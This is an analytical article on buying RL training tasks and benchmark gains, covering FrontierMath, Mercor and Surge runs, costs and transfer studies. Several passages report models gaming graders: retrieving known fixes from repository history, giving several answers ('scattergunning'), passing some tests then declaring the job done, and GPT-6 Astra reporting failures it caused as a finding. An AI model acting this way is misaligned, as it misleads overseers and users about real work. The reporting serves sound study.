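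Payment terms can strengthen the incentive. Under Surge's Trusted Program, some laboratories can train on a full dataset, evaluate the result and pay only if it "moves the metrics that matter". This helps buyers who worry about faulty tasks, but its effect on the data depends on the metric. Surge has a reason to sell useful tasks if the laboratory uses a private measure of how well customers' jobs turn out, whereas with a public benchmark it earns more by supplying tasks as close to that benchmark as it can without copying.

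### FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch's paper did not acknowledge this support until OpenAI introduced its o3 model on 20 December, with a FrontierMath score of about 25 per cent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January 2025. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and kept the problems out of email, and many hadn't known who was paying.

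Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, but it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was involved. It accepted that it should have done so systematically.

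Replying on LessWrong, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Several commenters found this unconvincing because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Others worried instead that a laboratory able to run the benchmark at will could try it on dozens of experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, so the benchmark would shape the model without entering the training data. In OpenAI's defence, one commenter pointed out that it already had plenty of hard problems to train on. Besiroglu argued that laboratories themselves benefit from clean tests. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until the held-out set was ready, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

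Epoch has since published separate results for the two groups of problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, by the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in the harder Tier 4, with solutions, and had never seen the other 20. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

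| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, scores in the first column would probably be higher. In Tier 4 they are much lower, perhaps because the held-out problems happen to be easier. In Tiers 1–3 they are 10 points higher, but Epoch found that the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in those tiers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +25 points, so the comparison can't exclude a sizeable benefit from access.

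The held-out set also can't show whether a model was trained on problems written to resemble the benchmark. If a developer hired mathematicians to write new problems in the style of FrontierMath, for which the problem statements would be enough guidance, its model would probably improve on the held-out problems as well as the rest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. If that figure covers the whole tier, the model must have solved nearly all the held-out problems, which memorised solutions can't explain, though practice on similar problems could still have helped.

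On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the set. For its newer Erdős benchmark, Epoch chose 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then can't have learned a solution from it, whoever paid for the problems. For later models, Epoch can leave out any problem solved before their training data ends.

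### Is training towards the test training for the job?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case against this kind of practice in November 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he tried to explain why models do so well on hard tests and then fail at simple things, such as fixing one bug without bringing back another. He said developers did not have to choose data for pretraining, because they used everything, but they do have to choose what to train on in RL. Researchers want good scores when the model comes out, so they ask what training would help with the tests, and he thought they often did this inadvertently. If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, their test scores will improve more than their usefulness.

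Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, but even more so.

Part of this was hearsay in 2025, and Sutskever presented it as such. The 2026 catalogues confirm that training tasks follow the tests and show that much of the resemblance is deliberate. They don't confirm the claim about generalisation, which is equally important to the argument. Patel suggested two interpretations of the problem. One is that the training is too narrow, in which case developers can add environments for the other things they want models to do. The other is that a model learns too little of general use from each environment, in which case adding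 more won't solve the problem.

The reply to Sutskever is that whether training for a test builds useful skills depends on the test. Learner drivers practise parallel parking for their driving test, which includes it because drivers have to park. GDPval samples professional work, so a model that improves on new tasks of that kind has improved at something people pay for. Mercor defends its catalogue in a similar way, saying that its datasets reflect the work models will do in production. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that laboratories favour "what's valuable and what is quantifiable".

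The reply is strong against contest programming but weaker as a general defence. Benchmarks leave out the loosely specified part of a job, and they cover little even of the work that a grader can score. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the tasks in an official list of occupations. Only 924 of 18,797 tasks had at least five benchmark prompts, and Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but include very few of those done by legal secretaries. True coverage is higher, because Mercor left out many benchmarks, including those that models have largely solved. Mercor also sells benchmarks, so it has an interest in finding gaps. But even if coverage were much higher, most work would still fall outside the benchmarks.

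An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would train two versions of one model, with equal compute and equally careful checking. Version A would train on tasks in GDPval's format, and version B on the same number of tasks from the same occupations in quite different formats. Researchers would then test both on GDPval and on new assignments that an independent organisation collects from working professionals, keeping the vague instructions and missing files. The people who needed the work would judge it without knowing which version did it. If A wins on GDPval and at least matches B on the assignments, practising for the test was good training for the job. If A wins on GDPval but loses on the assignments, Sutskever is right about that kind of practice. Because both versions do the same assignments, researchers also wouldn't have to decide whether 5 points on one test are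 worth 5 points on another.

The evidence so far comes from other benchmarks, not from assignments like these. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some benchmark items often raised scores on the rest of that benchmark but mostly not on related ones, which supports Sutskever's view. The related benchmarks were imperfect, though, because the untrained model scored close to chance on one of them, and another used science questions as a stand-in for logic puzzles. Surge's model improved on benchmarks outside its training set, which supports the reply, but all of them involved using software tools. The Chinese buyers who already train models with and without a purchased dataset would mainly need to add the independent assignments and a comparison set in another format.

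## How many points training on purchased tasks adds

Few buyers publish how much training on purchased tasks raises a model's scores, so most public figures come from companies that sell tasks or training. In the two best-documented runs, training on 1,000 to 2,000 expert-written tasks raised an open-weight model's score by about 11 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind. Scores on most other benchmarks rose too, but by less.

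| Run | Model | Training tasks | Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, September 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,928 | RL | APEX-Agents | 16.11% to 27.29% |
| Surge AI, CoreCraft | GLM 4.6 | 1,000 | RL | 150 held-out tasks | 25.37% to 36.76% |
| Surge AI, Toolathlon-style | Qwen3.5-122B | Not stated | Imitation, then RL | Held-out tasks | Up 17.3 points |

### Mercor's runs on APEX-Agents

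In September Mercor trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models, one with 397 billion weights and one with 35 billion, using RL alone, with no examples to imitate. The larger model gained 11.18 points, and Mercor puts the gain for both at 10 to 12. After training, the smaller model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which had passed about 18 per cent of the same tasks in January. The smaller model improved most in corporate law, and the larger one in management consulting.

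The training tasks have the same authors and template as the benchmark, so this was about the most favourable test Mercor could have chosen. Most of the improvement remained in a less favourable test, when Mercor moved the models to OpenCode, a harness that uses code and file commands instead of the office tools they had trained with. Both models also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the harness and the tasks were both new. The smaller model kept more of its gain in each case, probably because it had learned to rely on writing code during training, while the larger one kept using the office tools. On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, any changes were within the margin of error. The training evidently didn't damage the models' academic knowledge, but there is no sign that it added any.

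Mercor's earlier runs used the private training software of Applied Compute, a company that trains models for customers. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported in January that training on fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled an open model's pass@1 on APEX-Agents, and tripled it in corporate law. The score rose almost linearly during training, which they took as a sign that more data would keep helping. In February, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) trained a different model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, on almost 2,000 tasks. It reached 26.6 per cent in corporate law, the best score on the leaderboard, and rose from 17th to 4th by overall average score.

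The September run used about twice as many tasks as the January run, but multiplied the score by 1.7, compared with nearly 2 in January. The models differed, so this doesn't prove that returns diminish, but it doesn't support gains in proportion to the number of tasks either. The starting model matters a great deal. In June, Mercor (2026) reported that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 5 to 25 per cent on APEX-Agents with a training algorithm from another company, Trajectory Labs.

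The February model also improved on tests that Mercor hadn't built its training tasks to match. Mercor (2026) found in April that the model's score had risen from 26.5 to 34.6 per cent on the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon. Its score also rose from 52.5 to 58.2 per cent on APEX, which supplies the necessary files and requires no tools. The largest effect in any APEX field was in medicine, which APEX-Agents doesn't cover. The model also improved on GDPval.

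### Surge AI's runs

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6 with a single pass through 1,000 customer-support tasks in CoreCraft, then tested it on three outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 68.7 to 76.1 per cent on the retail part of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent on Toolathlon. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, its score rose from 91.0 to 95.5 per cent on cases that need several calls at once and from 91.5 to 93.5 per cent on simple ones.

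Toolathlon's tasks include managing servers and marking students' work, so a gain there is more surprising than one on τ²-Bench's retail cases. The model also became more consistent, solving 19 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

But the trained GLM 4.6 ranked much higher against other models on the held-out CoreCraft tasks than on Toolathlon. On CoreCraft it passed 36.8 per cent of tasks, level with GPT-5.1 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 33.5 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, passed 7.2 per cent. On Toolathlon, the trained model scored between Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.

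In a later run, Surge AI trained Qwen3.5-122B on its Toolathlon-style office tasks, first by having it imitate examples and then with RL. The model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL v4. Its score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5 per cent. Before RL, the model had often read the right files and worked out much of the answer but never written the document it had been asked for, so some of the improvement came from learning to complete tasks.

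Surge AI also reports that training Qwen3.5-122B on office tasks raised its score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro by 5.8 points, although none of the training tasks involved coding. Comparing attempts from before and after training, Surge found that the trained model reread the same material less often, made smaller changes to the code, and ran tests earlier and more often. One task required decoding escaped characters while keeping line endings intact. The untrained model did this correctly at first, then broke it to satisfy an outdated test, whereas the trained model identified the test as outdated.

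Surge concludes that office work taught the model to set the right goals and keep checking its progress towards them. The behavioural statistics fit that explanation, but the individual cases are weaker evidence because Surge chose ones that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. The model could also have improved through command-line practice or by looking up the known fixes. This may be the same training run as the Toolathlon-style one, since the base model and the number of task categories (27) match and both accounts describe a library-catalogue exercise. The tasks in that run included command-line work, which is also how models fix software. Surge also doesn't mention blocking access to the repositories' history, where Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had been retrieving the known fixes. The trained model's changes overlapped more with the original fixes, which would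 happen if it understood the bugs better or if it had looked up the answers.

### The share of the gain that carries over

Dividing the gain on an outside benchmark by the gain on held-out tasks, which resemble those the model practised, gives a rough carry-over share. A share of 100 per cent means the model improved equally on both.

| Training run | Outside benchmark | Outside gain (points) | Share of held-out gain |
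|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft (held-out gain 11.39) | τ²-Bench Retail | 7.4 | 65% |
| | Toolathlon | 6.8 | 60% |
| | BFCL, several calls | 4.5 | 40% |
| | BFCL, simple | 2.0 | 18% |
| Toolathlon-style (held-out gain 17.3) | Toolathlon | 9.6 | 55% |
| | τ²-Bench | 5.3 | 31% |
| | BFCL-V4 | 3.5 | 20% |
| Office work | SWE-Bench Pro | 5.8 | 34%, if this was the Toolathlon-style run |

CoreCraft's shares are higher because its held-out gain was smaller. Using the several-calls figure for BFCL, the average gain over the three outside benchmarks was 6.2 points for CoreCraft and 6.1 for the Toolathlon-style run. The Toolathlon-style run therefore gained more on its own kind of task but no more on the outside benchmarks, although the two runs used different versions of τ²-Bench and BFCL.

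The Toolathlon-style run's 55 per cent is also for Toolathlon, the benchmark its training set was named after. Surge kept Toolathlon's own tasks out of training, but the training tasks resemble them, so Toolathlon is a poor test of how well the training carries over to unrelated work. The shares of 31 and 20 per cent are better evidence of that.

Gains in points are harder to compare near the top of a scale. GLM 4.6 started at 91.0 per cent on BFCL's several-calls cases, so it could gain at most 9 points, and training removed half of its errors. On CoreCraft, training added 11.39 points but removed 15 per cent of the model's errors. Of the four results on benchmarks outside CoreCraft, the several-calls cases show the largest proportional fall in errors, but a smaller gain in points than τ²-Bench Retail or Toolathlon.

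The held-out gain is also uncertain. With 150 tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error on CoreCraft's 11.39 points could be as much as 10 points either way, though it is probably narrower because both versions of the model attempted the same tasks. If the true gain were 6 points, Toolathlon's share would be over 100 per cent, and if it were 16, the share would be 43 per cent. The estimate is therefore too imprecise for a forecaster to rely on the difference between shares of 40 and 60 per cent.

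### The cost of a point

Mercor hasn't published the price of its 1,928 tasks. At the usual $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $385,600 and $3.86 million. Dividing by the larger model's gain gives

$385,600 / 11.18 = about $34,000 per point

$3,856,000 / 11.18 = about $345,000 per point

At the same prices, CoreCraft's 1,000 tasks would cost about $18,000 to $176,000 per point. CoreCraft isn't necessarily the better buy, because points on its held-out tasks and on APEX-Agents measure different things.

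These figures exclude the cost of computing power. The legal and business information company Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on graphics processors for the final training run of its model Thomson-1.0-Large. Development of that model began with experiments on the same Qwen3.5-397B. If Mercor's run cost as much, compute would add at most $40,000 per point, which is more than the cheapest tasks and far less than the most expensive. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on the whole project, including staff, experts and vendors, but most of that went on things it can reuse, such as research and infrastructure.

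The price per point also falls when a developer reuses the tasks. Mercor trained two models on the same set, and each gained 10 to 12 points, so a developer training both would pay about half as much per point for tasks. The price of further points is unknown, since a second set of 1,928 tasks might add another 11 points or almost none.

### What else could have raised the scores

Mercor read through the untrained models' attempts before spending much on training, and found that many failures came from the harness. Python packages were missing, the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and the PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Mercor fixed or worked around these faults, let models retry after a malformed command, and added a notice telling them to wrap up when they were running out of room. The smaller model's average reward rose from 22.74 to 28.69 per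 cent without any training. Mercor estimates that one pass through the training tasks in the unrepaired harness would have added about as much.

Average reward and pass@1 are different measures, so one can't subtract those 6 points from the 11 that the larger model gained. Mercor made the repairs before its main run, so the before-and-after scores probably both come from the repaired harness. Repairs are more likely to be counted as part of the training gain when someone compares a newly trained model with an old leaderboard entry. Training in a faulty harness causes a related problem, because a model can raise its score by learning to avoid the broken PowerPoint tool.

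Faulty grading can also make tasks look less useful than they are. Mercor trained a model on just 32 tasks to test whether it could learn them at all. The model had much more trouble with tasks in which the grader compared files from before and after the attempt. Once Mercor switched to a better file-comparison tool, the model could learn those too, but a buyer using the original tool might have concluded that the tasks were bad.

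The training algorithm also made a difference. Attempts ranged from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the usual averaging over every token let the longest ones dominate each update. Giving each group of attempts equal weight added 3.9 points for the smaller model. Showing the wrap-up notice during training added 3.0 points, even though Mercor then tested the model without it. The score from a single run through the benchmark can vary by 1 to 3 points, so Mercor averaged three runs.

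Mercor concludes that algorithms mattered less than data, because its best algorithm change added 3.9 points while post-training as a whole added 10 to 12. But that total includes the benefit of the better algorithm. If the benefit was the same for the larger model, it accounts for about a third of the gain, and the rest required an RL method and a lot of computing power as well as the tasks. To measure how much the expert-written tasks contributed, Mercor would have had to train the same model in the same way on something else, such as free tasks from Prime Intellect's collection.

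CoreCraft has the same gap. Mehta and colleagues believe that its realism, variety and expert-written rubrics explain why the gains carried over. They left it to future work to test this by training another copy of the model on synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or a less complex company. Their results show that training on CoreCraft helped GLM 4.6, but a cheaper imitation might have helped just as much.

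In Surge's Toolathlon-style run, the model imitated examples before RL, and Surge doesn't say who or what produced them. If they came from a stronger model, part of the 17.3 points is skill copied from that model. A laboratory that already had the strongest model couldn't get that part of the gain, because it would have no better model to copy. Surge notes that the trained Qwen came within about a point of GPT-5.5 at medium effort on Toolathlon and τ²-Bench, which would be less impressive if GPT-5.5 or a similar model had written the examples. Mercor's September run and CoreCraft had no imitation stage, but their starting models may already have trained on similar purchased material. Analysts think Surge sells to Z.ai, the maker of GLM 4.6.

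Some of Mercor's gain may also reflect a weakness in its grading. A week after publishing the September run, Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents and changed the grading model to address "scattergunning", in which a model gives several answers to raise the chance that one is right. RL would encourage this wherever the grader gave credit for it. Mercor has released the trained models' attempts, so anyone could regrade them under the new rules and see how much of the 11-point gain remains.

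Even with perfect grading, the size of a gain depends on the scoring rule. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that training raised the share of rubric lines GLM-5.1 met on a legal benchmark from 85.3 to 91.3 per cent. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, by Harvey, the legal software company that owns the benchmark, reports that the trained model met every line on only 12.6 per cent of tasks. If each task had 23 lines and the model met each one independently, the same improvement would raise the share of tasks with every line met from about 3 to 12 per cent. A seller could therefore report a gain of 6 points or nearly 10.

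Nearly all of these results come from companies that profit when training on their tasks works, and they have little reason to publish failed runs. Scale AI reports consistent improvements from its environments but gives no figures. The Chinese buyers who blacklist vendors for poor data have presumably seen some of the failures. The average purchased dataset therefore probably adds less than the datasets in these published runs.

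### From open models to frontier models

Mercor's and Surge's models all started well below the frontier. Mercor now lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 per cent on APEX-Agents, three times the score of the trained Qwen3.5-397B. When Vidgen and colleagues introduced the benchmark in January, the best score was 24.0 per cent. Frontier developers may well have bought tasks like Mercor's since, but dividing the 58-point rise by 11 wouldn't show how many sets they bought, because the gains from separate sets needn't add up and the benchmark itself may have changed between the two scores.

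Training runs for coding have started from models closer to the frontier. Surge has trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 on 1,700 coding tasks. Cognition, which sells a coding agent rather than data, has trained both that model and its successor. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-1.7* that Cognition's training raised Kimi K2.7 from 30.1 to 42.3 per cent on FrontierCode, the company's own benchmark, and from 72.7 to 81.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They attribute the gains to a mixture of better data, infrastructure and training methods.

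Cognition's next round of training, described in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), started from Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive RL for coding. The training raised Kimi K3's score from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode and from 88.3 to 92.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, roughly half the gains of the previous round. Even before this training, Kimi K3 scored higher than its predecessor had after Cognition's training, so the new general release added more than the earlier specialised training had.

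Applied Compute has observed that larger models tend to improve faster on new tasks. Its coding agent based on Kimi K3 took a day to match the performance that a model about a tenth of the size had reached in several days. This is compatible with Cognition's shrinking gains, because a frontier model may learn quickly from tasks that are new to it and still gain little from another thousand of a kind it has practised for months.

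A model can match the frontier on one test and be far behind on a harder one. SWE-2 scored 92.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above Claude Fable 5.1's 91.4, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 27.3 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8.

Based on these runs, a few thousand well-matched tasks could plausibly account for a difference of about 5 points between two strong models, or 10 or more between weaker ones. The runs can't establish how much of any frontier model's score came from purchased tasks. Measuring that would require the developer's purchase records and a version of the model trained without those tasks.

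## Whether the gains carry over to other work

Surge and Mercor tested their trained models mostly on tool use and office work, which are fairly close to the tasks they sell. Researchers at Meta, Fudan University and Salesforce, who were not selling the tasks, have measured transfer between settings that have much less in common. They trained mostly small models on public games, simulators and synthetic tasks, so their results show how far the effects of RL spread but not what expert writing adds.

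### Training in one environment, testing in others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in one text-based environment at a time and tested it in three others. In WebShop, the model looks for a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it finds and moves household objects, and in SciWorld, it does similar but harder tasks in a laboratory. In Sokoban, a puzzle, it must push a box to a target without getting it stuck. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

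| Trained by RL in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

The model improved by 20 to 61 points in the environment it trained in (bold) and got worse in every other one, by 4 to 5 points on average. (The average is uncertain because the paper gives 17.8 instead of 30.5 for one of these results in a later comparison.)

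Plain Llama almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the starting model had already been trained to imitate examples from every environment except Sokoban. In a second set of runs without those examples, some losses were much larger. Training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent. But the model had just learned WebShop in 20 steps of RL, so the drop may reflect how easily a model forgets a new skill more than damage to its general ability.

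Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used much the same design and mostly found small gains outside the training environment. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, using five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a search-engine quiz called SearchQA, a crafting game called TextCraft and a grid world called BabyAI. The smaller model gained an average of 51 points in the environment it trained in and 3.3 points in the others. The larger model gained 41 and 3.4 points. The carry-over share was therefore 7 or 8 per cent, compared with 18 to 65 per cent in Surge's runs. Scores fell in 12 of the 40 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment.

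Some individual effects were much larger than the averages. Training in SearchQA raised the 7-billion model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1 per cent. Both environments depend on searching, and the untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search box, while the trained one picked out the key details. Training in BabyAI instead lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 per cent. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which led the model to rely on a list that WebShop doesn't provide. But the 3-billion model also trained in BabyAI, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 per cent, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

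Results from the two studies also conflict on whether training in ALFWorld helps with WebShop. It raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score by almost 6 points, but cut Llama's by more than half in the runs without imitation. How much one environment helps with another depends on the model and on what it learned beforehand, so forecasters can't apply a single figure to every model.

Training in several environments avoided most of the losses. After the 7-billion-parameter model had learned WebShop, Xi and colleagues trained it in TextCraft. It ended up slightly better at TextCraft than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3 per cent. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training in them together. This is encouraging for a laboratory with hundreds of environments, though it also suggests that the laboratory gets broad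 ability largely by paying for environments that cover many kinds of task.

### Clutter and realism

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that limit losses elsewhere. SciWorld limited them most, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism doesn't explain this order. A model trained on Sokoban's abstract puzzles scored higher in SciWorld's laboratory than one trained on ALFWorld's household tasks, even though the household tasks look far more like laboratory work.

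They suggest two other properties. One is how much information the model has to read at each step, which was about 1,570 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,850 and 3,110 in the others. The other is how much planning a task needs, measured by the average length of an attempt. Four environments are very few for this comparison, and the planning measure barely separates the worst, ALFWorld, where attempts averaged 42.0 steps, from the best, SciWorld, where they averaged 43.5.

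The evidence about information is stronger because the researchers also changed it directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task. Scores in other environments rose in 11 of 15 comparisons. The model trained in WebShop scored 25.8 per cent in ALFWorld with the added details and 17.0 per cent without them. That was the only one of the 15 results above the starting model's score, so the details mostly reduced the drop in scores that training caused in other environments.

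Mehta and colleagues wrote that gains from CoreCraft carried over to other work partly because it is realistic, but most of its records are irrelevant to any given task. If the irrelevant records account for much of the benefit, a developer could generate such records with a short program instead of paying experts for that part. Nobody has tested this on a model as large as the one trained in CoreCraft.

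### What RL changes in a terminal agent

A terminal agent is a model that works by typing commands into a computer. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model gets individual skills, such as writing a search command, from pretraining and imitation. They argue that RL mainly changes its working habits: when it explores, checks a result, or gives up on a failing approach.

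Researchers used RL to train Qwen3-8B on synthetic tasks, and had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills appeared in the model's attempts at 589 benchmark tasks before and after the training. Skills that tended to appear together before RL still did afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of attempts. The skills the model used for each task changed much more. It often no longer used similar skills on pairs of tasks that it had approached similarly before RL, and the before-and-after correlation for task similarity was only 0.27.

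They also tried to predict from these records which attempts had succeeded. They measured how often the predictions ranked a random success above a random failure, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based on habits scored 0.64 before RL and 0.74 after it, while those based on skills stayed around 0.55.

That comparison can understate the value of skills because the records show whether a skill appeared in an attempt, not whether the model used it correctly. A faulty search command counts the same as a good one. A habit can also accompany success without causing it. When Yao and colleagues rewarded the model for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but solved no more tasks. Penalising it for repeating itself did help. Surge observed that its model tested code earlier and more often after office training, but this doesn't establish that testing raised its score.

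Their most useful experiment varied the subjects in the training set. The tasks fell into eight subjects, and the held-out tasks covered all eight.

| Subjects trained by RL | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 32.3% |
| Two (debugging and systems) | 49.2% |
| Four | 53.6% |
| Six | 55.2% |
| Eight | 53.9% |

Training on two subjects produced almost four fifths of the gain from training on all eight. The score on data processing, which the two-subject run left out, rose from 29.2 to 47.7 per cent. The two-subject run used about 800 tasks, compared with about 3,500 in the full set, so the remaining difference may come from the number of tasks rather than the number of subjects.

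However, all the held-out tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks and used the same tools and style of grading, so they show transfer to a new subject in a familiar format. On four outside terminal benchmarks, RL raised the model's average score from 12.5 to 19.4 per cent. The model still solved only 9.7 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the best models score above 90 per cent.

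### Habits, knowledge and tricks

These experiments suggest that a model could learn three things from a purchased task, and that each would carry over differently. A model trained on many valuation tasks like the Halden one might learn to read every file before it starts, a habit that helps almost anywhere. It might learn that a takeover can create extra shares, which helps with valuations and little else. Or it might learn to state several share prices, because the grader accepts an answer if one of them is right.

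| What the model learned | Another subject, same tools and grader | Same subject, different format | Same tasks, stricter grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| General habits | Improves | Improves | Keeps the gain |
| Knowledge of the subject | Little change | Improves | Keeps the gain |
| Tricks that suit the grader | Improves | Little change, or a loss | Loses the gain |

Yao and colleagues' subject experiment can't separate tricks from habits by itself, because the two look alike in the first test. The improvement on outside benchmarks is better evidence for habits, and so is the finding that Mercor's models kept most of their gain in a new harness.

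Knowledge seems to matter too, partly because a model needs knowledge to apply its habits to. Yao and colleagues trained two copies of the model to imitate equally large sets of examples, one narrow and one covering more skills. The copies scored about the same after imitation, but the one trained on the broader set was well ahead after both had been through RL. A buyer who tested the examples straight after imitation would have wrongly concluded that breadth added nothing. Training on examples can also protect the skills they cover while leaving other skills more likely to decline. After Llama was trained on examples that left out Sokoban, training in WebShop lowered its Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent. Without those examples, the same WebShop training left its Sokoban score almost unchanged.

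In an early run by Yao and colleagues, which used unfiltered tasks and gave partial credit, the model learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the job finished. Its scores rose during training and on held-out tasks from the same source, but fell on outside benchmarks. Starting from the broader examples largely fixed this, perhaps because a model that can do the task gains less from a shortcut. Better graders also helped. When RL used fewer than 30 per cent of the original tasks, chosen mainly for sound grading, the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 30 per cent larger, on average across models from 2 billion to 27 billion weights.

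A model can also get worse at other tasks by learning behaviour that suits only one environment. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama on ALFWorld without letting it write out its reasoning, it gained 51 points there in one run, compared with 47 when it did write it out, but its WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 0.8 per cent. The version without written reasoning would have looked better on a held-out ALFWorld test, which would not have shown the loss on WebShop.

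### Two models level on benchmarks and 17 points apart at work

Outsiders can't retrain a frontier model to run experiments like these, but they can compare its benchmark scores with its results on work that nobody wrote as a benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65 per cent each. The two were also close on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, with Astra at 166 and Fable at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

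In November the index predicted scores on the staff tasks less well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found the two successors roughly level on the index, but on the staff tasks Astra again averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

One possible reason is that OpenAI's training tasks follow the benchmarks more closely than Anthropic's, as Sutskever's explanation would predict. Neither company discloses enough to check this. A simpler explanation is that models with equal averages can be good at different things. In Lee's breakdown of the earlier pair, Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with Fable's 167 in software engineering. Epoch's staff do a lot of coding and data analysis and presumably little theorem proving.

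Another test of professional work ranked the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. They made the tasks with 14 specialised data companies. These tasks may be closer than Epoch's own work to what laboratories buy, but there is no public evidence that either model trained on material from those companies. The 17-point gap is good evidence that an index can miss a large difference at one workplace, but weak evidence about which model is more useful in general.

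In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In the same round, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Both models had enough knowledge to do the work but lacked judgement about whether the result made sense. Such judgement is hard to put in a rubric, so purchased tasks probably teach it less well than they teach coding.

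### Work that is hard to check

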